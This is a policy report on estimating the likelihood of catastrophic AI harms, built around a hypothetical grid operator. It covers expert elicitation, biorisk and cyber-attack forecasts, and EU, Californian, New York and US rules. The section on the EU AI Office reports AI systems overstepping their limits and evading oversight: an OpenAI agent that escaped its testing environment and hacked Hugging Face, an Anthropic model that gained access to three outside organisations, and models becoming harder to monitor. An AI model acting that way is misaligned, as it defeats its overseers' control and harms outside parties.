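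The Royal Academy of Engineering wants guidance to stop well-prepared-for risks, "particularly likely ones", from losing funding priority. But whoever applies that guidance will have to decide which risks are likely. The Academy suggests that its chart could indicate likelihood, though it did not investigate how.

In *Academy comments on government response to Covid Inquiry module*, the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the government's promise of a pilot and expected the focus on preparedness to help drive action. By July 2025 the UK Government was setting up a group of academics and industry experts to advise on the pilot's method. It said the pilot aimed to consider both the impact of a broader range of scenarios and the country's capabilities to respond to them.

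Officials have toughened their existing checks on preparedness. The Cabinet Office reported in July 2026 that a dedicated team had for the first time challenged the findings of its internal assessment of national capabilities. But the UK government still chose the most significant risks in the 2026 register by likelihood and impact.

Keeping both measures seems right. A gap in preparedness is good evidence that there is useful work to do, and it may be the best way to choose between two harms of similar size and likelihood, but it is a poor reason to put an unlikely harm ahead of a likely one. A useful pilot would rank the same risks by both methods and examine those whose rank changed most, because that is where ignoring likelihood makes the most difference.

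### Whether every budget implies probabilities

People who want probabilities in the register argue that anyone who prefers to do without them still uses them implicitly. If Ostler spends £30 million a year to avert a £6 billion loss, it is acting as though the loss has at least a 0.5% chance of happening. On this view, leaving the cell blank merely hides that probability. Sunstein quotes a strong version of the argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

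The argument depends on several assumptions, some much weaker than others. One is that Ostler spends the money to reduce expected loss. It might instead want to satisfy a customer or a regulator, or it might want insurance. A company willing to pay twice the expected loss to avoid a disaster would buy the backup measures at a probability of only 0.25%. Anyone who knows Ostler's motives can correct for them.

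Another assumption is that people choose consistently enough for one set of probabilities to explain their choices. Farber describes a classic experiment that counts against this. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. They therefore seem to think that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are red when they bet on red, and that fewer than half are blue when they bet on blue. These beliefs cannot both be true, so no single probability explains their choices.

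Friedman's claim fails as a description of what people do. It might still hold as advice about how they ought to choose, if one calls these people irrational. But Farber thinks their caution may be reasonable outside the laboratory, where not knowing the odds is often a sign that we have misunderstood the situation in other ways too.

The argument also assumes that a budget reveals a specific probability, but a decision to buy or not to buy reveals only a lower or upper bound. Ostler's decision to buy the backup measures implies that the chance of an outage is at least 0.5%, so it could be 0.6% or 60%. Its decision not to pay for sewage testing implies that the chance of an outbreak is at most 0.1%, and it could be zero.

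More choices give tighter bounds. Suppose the grid operator sells the backup measures in two parts. The control software and spare controllers cost £10 million a year and would avert £4 billion in losses, so they break even at an annual probability of 0.25%. Adding the restart crews costs another £20 million a year and would avert another £2 billion, so they break even at 1%. If Ostler buys the equipment but not the crews, its choice implies a probability between 0.25% and 1%. Its budget would imply one exact figure only if it could adjust its spending pound by pound and did so perfectly, which few organisations do when budgeting for a catastrophe.

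Choices made under a fixed budget reveal even less about likelihoods. If Ostler has only £40 million, it can afford the standby copy with either the backup measures or the sewage testing. The testing would avert about four times as much harm per event, so choosing the backup measures implies only that an outage is at least about four times as likely as an outbreak, leaving aside the £5 million difference in cost. It doesn't imply that an outbreak has less than a 0.1% chance.

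Finally, implied probabilities show how someone behaves, though some people take them as evidence about the world. Sunstein points out that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strange noises also imply probabilities. Nobody would use those to estimate traffic risk. Similarly, if Ostler's budget implies a 0.5% chance of an outage, Ostler may have just copied last year's budget.

The reply about bounds is correct, and Ostler can keep its register without inventing exact probabilities, but it should still record the bounds rather than leave cells blank. If Ostler is free to buy all three safeguards and buys only the standby copy and the backup measures, it should write "at least 1% a year" beside the service failure, "at least 0.5%" beside the outage and "at most 0.1%" beside the outbreak. A biologist who thinks an engineered outbreak has a 0.3% chance each year would then know to challenge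 Ostler's decision not to buy the outbreak safeguard.

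## Adding a judged probability

The biologist's 0.3% would be a judged probability. It is also the median expert's answer in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how well people predict. Ostler can't check such a figure against past events, but it can find out how the experts arrived at it, how far they disagreed, and whether the disagreement is large enough to change what Ostler buys.

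### From opinions to a range

*Expert elicitation* means questioning specialists in a structured way to get numbers that records cannot supply. Many versions follow the Delphi method of the 1960s, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarises as repeated rounds of answers with anonymous feedback between them. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, describes its own version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Experts first estimate alone, so that a confident colleague doesn't set the figure for everyone. They each give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and an analyst combines the results.

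Somebody has to break the harm into steps before the questions begin. Ostler did this for the outage when it filled in its register. Suppose its experts now give a range for each step and are 90% confident in each range.

| Step, over two years | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts an attack with the model | 5% | 20% | 80% | 16 |
| The group gets into the grid's control systems | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 4 |
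| The failure spreads nationwide | 5% | 10% | 20% | 4 |

The middle values multiply to 0.1%, as before. The three low values multiply to 0.006% and the three high values to 1.6%, which is 256 times as much. If the errors are independent, though, all three steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Analysts usually deal with this by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. For ranges like these, which extend by the same factor above and below the middle, a formula gives nearly the same answer. If w is a step's high value divided by its low value, and W is the same ratio for the combined range, then

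ln W = √[(ln w₁)² + (ln w₂)² + (ln w₃)²].

Here W is about 30, so the combined range runs from about 0.02% to 0.5%.

The squared term for the chance of an attempt makes up two thirds of the total under the square root, so this step contributes most of the uncertainty in the result. If Ostler learned that chance exactly, the combined range would shrink from 30-fold to 7-fold. Learning the exact chance of getting into the control systems would only shrink it to 22-fold. Ostler should therefore spend its next research money on intelligence about attackers, even if its engineers would rather test the defences.

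Assuming independence can make the range too narrow, because someone who worries about one step tends to worry about the others, as Ostler's colleague did when the register was first drafted. When that happens, the true width is closer to 256-fold. SaferAI's researchers allow for this by drawing all the values in each simulation from a single expert.

### A forecast attached to a capability

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

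| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping the most capable models' weights private, making the models harder to trick, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together they lower the forecast by 0.85 percentage points, which would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people. An AI company couldn't claim the whole reduction for its own safeguards, because part of it depends on the screening law.

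Capability thresholds are usually an alternative to estimating risk, but these forecasts combine the two. They estimate how much the risk would grow once AI crossed a threshold, here about fivefold, which gives some idea of how useful the safeguards are. The experts also don't have to predict when AI will reach the threshold. This helps because most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

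Read literally, the table then put the risk at 1.5%. I doubt all the experts would have accepted this. Someone who expects no AI to pass a test before 2030 probably imagines that any model that passes it will also be far more capable in other ways. If a model passes five years early, the test may have been a weaker sign of danger than it seemed.

A later survey supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to a very similar question about 2028. AI had passed the virology test by the time they answered, yet their median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the panel was mostly different and the definition had changed slightly. Still, a company whose model crosses a threshold should ask its experts again instead of taking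 the new risk from an old table.

### Models of AI-enabled cyber attack

Biologists have to rely heavily on judgement because there is so little history, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident data. The most detailed attempt to use those data is SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

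For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the calculation without AI is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

Each input has a documented origin. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers. They estimated that 200 were gangs of roughly ten people, that 40% of these gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of that subset both stole and locked data, and that 29% of the gangs still left got in through the kind of software flaw being modelled. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range of one to 40.

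The next task was to estimate how AI changes the inputs. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached estimated each input for an attacker whose AI could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates per round for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, the researchers used simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as specialists with different backgrounds.

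In the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The ranges were wide. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts put an attacker's chance of getting into a company's network between 18% and 93%. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

In the other two scenarios the calculated risk fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. This difference had little to do with attackers, but it removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average. An analyst who looked only at the final figure could have mistaken the drop for evidence that AI made espionage less dangerous.

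The method has a more basic difficulty with unprecedented harms. If nobody has ever attempted a type of attack, the starting model has zero attackers, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a realistic number in such a case is a different problem from estimating a change in an existing crime. They also favoured common attacks when choosing scenarios.

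Their largest power-grid scenario cuts off about a million American customers. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a July 2026 report by van der Merwe considers an attack that would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyber attack on a grid. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to the chance of a disaster on that scale.

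Other researchers ask directly how much a capability would change the risk. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti studied worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of code that the worst worms need. Under that assumption, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and the researchers stress the uncertainty. Anyone using the result to set a budget would also need the starting probability.

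### The case against the numbers

Experts and skilled forecasters can disagree widely. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a well-known example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 89 of them superforecasters. After months of discussion, the median expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

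Experts and superforecasters have more recently given closer estimates for a milder event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. This doesn't show that the two groups would now agree about extinction.

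A median can also hide disagreement within a panel. The middle half of the 77 outbreak forecasts reported by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimate depends on the choice of panel too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts put the five-year chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyber attacks above 10%, even with practical safeguards. A yearly risk of 0.3% is only 1.5% over five years. The events differ, since the larger survey included cyber attacks and counted financial losses, but a hurried manager could easily use either figure to fill the same row.

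Forecasts of such a rare outbreak take too long to test against what happens. Suppose one forecaster gives the outbreak a 0.005% chance each year and another gives it 1%. It would take about 300 years without an outbreak before the record favoured the lower forecast by 20 to 1. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation among the field's unsolved problems.

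Researchers can, however, score forecasts of the steps. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which AI made no significant difference. These were the median forecasts of how many novices would finish the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
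| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three medians were too high, and the people who knew most about viruses did worst, though the groups were small. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their outbreak forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a sensible response to modest evidence. But the 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, fairly close to everyone else's, so skill at predicting a laboratory result doesn't settle how likely an outbreak is.

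The remaining objection is *false precision*. "$102 million a year" looks exact, but the number of gangs could be anywhere from one to 40. When the ranges for attempts and damage are included too, the formula used for Ostler's outage gives a 90-fold range for the total, even if the 6.4% is exactly right. A manager who copies only "$102 million" into a register leaves out this uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

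### Why state a range at all

The usual reply is that readers can check a stated range, unlike a hidden assumption. For example, in estimating the number of ransomware gangs, Murray and colleagues admit that the evidence on what share of gangs both steal and lock data is unclear, and that they chose 40% because one source had a directly usable figure. A critic who thinks the share is 80% can double the estimated number of gangs and the yearly loss in a few seconds, but can't make a similar adjustment to Anthropic's "very low" or to a blank cell.

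This is a good argument for publishing the working, but publication reveals only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. In a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic named Fabien argued that splitting a risk into narrow questions can conceal the most important disagreements. Experts may agree on every step but disagree about the total because they reject how the modeller combined the steps. For example, more attackers may take up a crime once AI makes it profitable, and defenders may spend more once losses rise. A model that treats its inputs as independent omits both effects, even if its ranges fairly reflect the uncertainty in each input.

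SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that people answering one broad question often have different scenarios in mind. They accepted that their models miss the reactions Fabien described, and said they would also like to ask experts for the total directly and compare the answers.

Ostler can do this with little extra work by asking each expert for the chance of the whole outage after they have estimated the three steps. If the step estimates multiply to 0.1% but most experts put the whole outage at 1%, the experts probably either know about a route to an outage that the steps leave out or haven't thought through what their own answers imply. An hour's discussion should show which explanation is right.

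### When a range is narrow enough

Before judging whether a range is useful, Ostler should work out the probability at which its decision would change, which for a purchase is the break-even probability. The range is useful, however wide, if every reasonable way of reading it leads to the same decision.

Sewage testing is worth buying if the chance of an outbreak is above 0.1% a year. The middle half of the panel's forecasts runs from 0.005% to 1%, on both sides of that threshold, but expected loss depends on the average. A quarter of the forecasters gave 1% or more, so if Ostler gives everyone equal weight, the average is at least 0.25%, even if all the others answered zero. The survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, but if only half of the risk came from engineered diseases, the average would still be at least 0.125%.

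To reject the testing on these figures, Ostler would have to give the most worried quarter of the panel much less weight than the rest, and explain why. It should also check that the result doesn't depend on one or two people, because a single answer of 10% would raise the average of 77 forecasts by 0.13 percentage points. Here the result depends on about 19 people. The panel's range narrowed after the trial, so Ostler should repeat the calculation with the newer forecasts. Before any allowance for accidents, the testing would remain worth buying if the top quarter still gave at least 0.4%.

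The decision to release Ostler's model is harder. The model is allowed to add at most 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outage. The top of the experts' range is about 0.27% a year if their errors are independent, which is just inside the limit, but about 0.8% if their errors are correlated. Nobody has tested whether the errors are independent, and changing that assumption could reverse the decision. The range is therefore too wide to use here, and Ostler should rely on its capability threshold instead.

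A range that is too wide can still show how much to spend on narrowing it. Suppose Ostler thinks the yearly chance of an outage from any cause is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The average, 1.05%, is above the 0.5% at which the backup measures break even, so Ostler should buy them. But if the true chance is 0.1%, Ostler will waste a net £24 million a year. A study that reliably revealed the true figure would have an even chance of preventing that waste, so it would be worth up to £12 million for each year the answer stayed valid. If the study costs more than that, Ostler should buy the measures and accept the uncertainty.

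## What AI laws and codes accept

Ostler can decide for itself how much uncertainty to accept when it buys backup measures for a power grid, but it has less freedom when it assesses the dangers of its own model, because governments have begun to regulate those assessments. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover the most capable models, and the US government has obtained voluntary commitments from the companies that build them. Many of these companies had already made promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

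A company with no frequency estimate needs to know whether it may rely on a capability threshold, whether it must also estimate how likely the harm is, and whether it may give that estimate in words.

| Instrument | Legal force | Capability threshold | Estimate of likelihood | Estimate in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Accepted as one option | Optional | No form prescribed |
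| EU code of practice, 2025 | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Required for the main risks | Required | Accepted |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Binding | Required | Not expressly required | No form prescribed |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Required | Not expressly required | No form prescribed |
| US federal measures, 2026 | Voluntary on paper | No published method | No published method | No published method |

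### The EU code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risk" from their most advanced models, for now mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act relatively vague about how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail.

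For each systemic risk, companies that sign the code must set tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may add an estimate of risk to a tier, but they can't leave the capabilities out. They must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and at least one tier must be higher than the model's present level. Companies may use other criteria instead for some risks, but not for the four that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If Ostler signs, it will therefore need a capability threshold for attacks on power grids in the EU.

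Ostler must also "estimate the probability and severity of harm", even if its model is below every threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that companies have typically only compared test results with their thresholds, so this duty goes beyond normal practice.

The estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". One of the drafters' examples combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Ostler would be permitted to describe its outage in those terms. Neither Ostler nor Anthropic, which uses "very low", would have to say what range of probability its term covers.

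A company has to make the estimate even if the event has never happened, but the estimate doesn't have to rest on a record of past events. Samwald and colleagues list incident data among the sources a company might use, along with forecasts and expert interviews. They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully.

Signatories to the code must also write scenarios for each risk and use them when they model it, but they choose how many to write and in how much detail. The code sets no plausibility cut-off, so Ostler could submit both its reasonable worst case and the worse outages from its conditional analysis, though neither would replace the threshold.

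Signatories that describe a harm only as "unlikely" risk falling short of other requirements. They must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that will rise as methods improve. If detailed models of cyber attacks become common, the AI Office, which enforces the rules, could reasonably expect Ostler to have one. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) already favoured numerical tiers, with systematic qualitative modelling for cases where numerical estimates don't work.

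A signatory must also justify its claim that the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable. Suppose Ostler's model is just below the thresholds for grid attacks and for biological weapons. Knowing that the model reached neither threshold isn't enough to estimate the overall risk, so Ostler also needs some idea of how likely each harm is. The code sets no maximum for overall risk, so Ostler proposes and defends its own limit.

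The same is true of the safety margin, which must allow for abilities that tests miss, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Ostler's nine-month warning level is one such margin, but Ostler could not determine from the code whether nine months is enough.

Before selling a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. Ostler's note that its threshold "assumes 20 groups a year" belongs in this report. A company may also have to review its whole framework after a near miss, even one involving a competitor's similar model.

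The thresholds come from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. The EU code removed most of that choice by requiring signatories to have both a capability threshold and an estimate of likelihood, and to show both to a regulator.

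### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

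Two incidents from the summer then gave the AI Office more specific questions to ask. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

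Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office had published no finding on whether any company's thresholds or likelihood estimates were adequate. It had complained that the volunteered documents contained too little information.

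Companies could easily mistake permission to use a method for approval of how they used it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. But the endorsement doesn't cover how any company uses the code, and the code's first objective includes a warning that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". If Ostler writes "unlikely" without giving reasons, it has used a permitted format but may still have done a bad assessment.

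The office will find adequacy hard to judge. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so officials can't easily compare biological tests across companies. An open letter that Uuk summarises says the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including test results.

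A formal investigation might also fail to establish whether the companies' risk assessments were good enough, because the companies could win on the Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

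### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. If Ostler meets both conditions, it must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law therefore requires capability thresholds, and the word "could" sets no minimum probability.

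Ostler must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law does not require a probability, in numbers or in words, or prescribe a method of assessment.

The definition of catastrophic risk includes likelihood, because it requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

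Ostler's outage may not fit this definition. In its scenario, a group uses the model to find a weakness and write the attack code. If the group directs the attack, the model isn't acting without meaningful human oversight. The expert-help category doesn't include cyber attacks. The law would more clearly cover a version in which the group gives the model a general goal and leaves it to break into the grid on its own.

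A court also might not count most of the loss as damage to property. Ostler's conditional analysis put the damage at £10 billion, but nearly all of that is lost output. Ostler would have a stronger case if it counted deaths and serious injuries, but it has never estimated these carefully because the economic score alone put the outage at the top of its impact scale.

#### What "foreseeable" and "material" ask for

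In ordinary legal use, an event is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated something like it. The event doesn't need to have a known frequency or even be probable. Ostler lists the outage in its own register, so it could hardly claim that the outage was unforeseeable. The requirement is more likely to exclude events that no analyst has thought of.

*Material* is harder to satisfy without some view of likelihood. The law doesn't define the word. In American securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. That case concerned what a company must tell its investors, and a court doesn't have to apply it to AI. If one did, a very large harm could be material even at a low probability. Ostler would then need only a rough estimate of likelihood,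 and a band would probably be enough. No court appears to have ruled on either word under SB 53.

The rules on honesty give Ostler another reason to write its estimate down. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An estimate of "between 0.2% and 1% over two years, low confidence, for these reasons" is easier to defend after a disaster than "negligible".

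A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework. This makes if-then commitments that were once only promises legally enforceable, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A 3% fine under the EU's rules would be €60 million for a company with sales of €2 billion. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that promises less is less likely to break its commitments. Ostler can weaken its threshold without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

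### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version replaced a "safety and security protocol" aimed at "critical harm" with a framework that describes how the developer handles thresholds for catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks. A company can therefore give both states the same information about thresholds and likelihood.

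The original version would have demanded more from a company without a frequency estimate because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Ostler would have had to consider how likely people were to misuse its model, the part of its estimate with the least evidence. California's "foreseeable" is easier to apply to an unprecedented attack, and it brings more risks within the law.

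The original also barred a company from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The amendments dropped this ban, but the idea is still important in American negligence law, where a company may have to pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

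B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the loss. Dividing both sides by L gives P > B/L, which is the break-even probability again.

A company can sometimes pass or fail this test even when P is known only roughly. Suppose extra monitoring would cost Ostler £2 million a year and stop half of the attacks that would otherwise cause a £10 billion outage. It would avert an average of £5 billion per attack, so it would break even if the yearly probability of such an attack were 0.04%. In Ostler's register, the chance of an outage that depends on its model is roughly 0.1–0.5% a year. The monitoring is worth its cost across that whole range, and Ostler would struggle to argue that leaving it out was reasonable. If the monitoring cost £15 million a year, it would break even at 0.3%, in the middle of the range, and the argument would be much harder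 to settle. Courts don't apply Hand's formula mechanically, but it shows why a company has to do more to meet a standard based on "unreasonable" risk than one based on "foreseeable" risk.

New York's requirements could still become stricter. The law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which may make rules to implement it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to asking companies for estimates of rare losses. The law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and nobody has yet tested a framework against it.

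### The US federal government

No US federal measure has publicly prescribed a method for assessing catastrophic risk from AI. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

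Ostler can't learn from this episode what the government would accept. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November, reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Federal testers may be using capability thresholds, estimates of likelihood, both or neither. A company could meet all of California's requirements, and federal officials could still object to its model for reasons it couldn't have prepared for.

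The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a federal standard to audit against. Until then, they can check whether a company follows its own framework, but they have no federal rule for judging the framework itself.

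Those standards could require an estimate of likelihood, or they could cover only who must sign which documents. Either way, they are unlikely to replace the state laws on this point. California allows a company to follow designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only for reporting safety incidents, so Ostler would still need to publish its thresholds.

### One company, several definitions

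Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their main safety policies separate from the documents that explain how they meet their legal duties. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own definition of catastrophic risk, distinct from the statutory ones, and the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025.

The definitions cover different harms. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyber attacks. California's definition includes cyber attacks that a model carries out without human oversight, and the EU code makes cyber attacks one of its four main risks. A company that copied Anthropic's policy and published nothing else would therefore have no threshold for cyber attacks, which both regulators expect it to assess.

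Risk ratings for one level of harm also don't carry over to another. If a voluntary report rates the risk of a disaster that kills thousands as "very low", a reader who applies that rating to California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries will probably underestimate the risk, because smaller disasters are usually more common.

Whether a court can enforce a company's promise to pause, for example, also depends partly on which document contains it. California's penalty applies to breaches of the framework that the law requires. A company could therefore put its strictest promises in a voluntary policy and drop them later without breaking that rule, although the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk might still apply.

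Ostler uses a single analysis of the outage but makes a separate estimate for each definition. For its own register, it estimates the chance that a group using the model blacks out the whole country for up to a week. For California, it has to estimate the chance that the model, acting without meaningful oversight, contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. California's definition covers fewer kinds of attack but requires less damage, so Ostler can't work out either probability from the other.

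## What nuclear and environmental regulators have accepted

Nuclear regulators have had about seventy years to learn whether the methods they accept are good enough, much longer than AI regulators have had. When American engineers designed the first commercial reactors in the 1950s, they had no record of accidents to help them estimate how often a reactor would melt down. Regulators licensed the plants anyway, provided the designers showed that each plant would survive certain accidents.

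### Assuming that the pipe breaks

A *design-basis accident* is a set of failures that designers must assume will happen and must show the plant can withstand. The best-known one for water-cooled reactors begins with a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers also assume that the plant loses outside electricity and that one piece of safety equipment fails. US rules require them to show, among other things, that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

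This is a conditional scenario with a pass mark, like a bank stress test. An inspector can check the temperature calculation without knowing how often large pipes break. The weakness is that designers concentrate on the accidents they are told to assume.

The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study exposed this weakness. Its researchers, led by Norman Rasmussen, started from many possible faults and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added the results for all the paths that ended in a melted core, which gave about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was a judged probability because it came from a model rather than a count of meltdowns, but many of the inputs came from records of real pumps, valves and generators.

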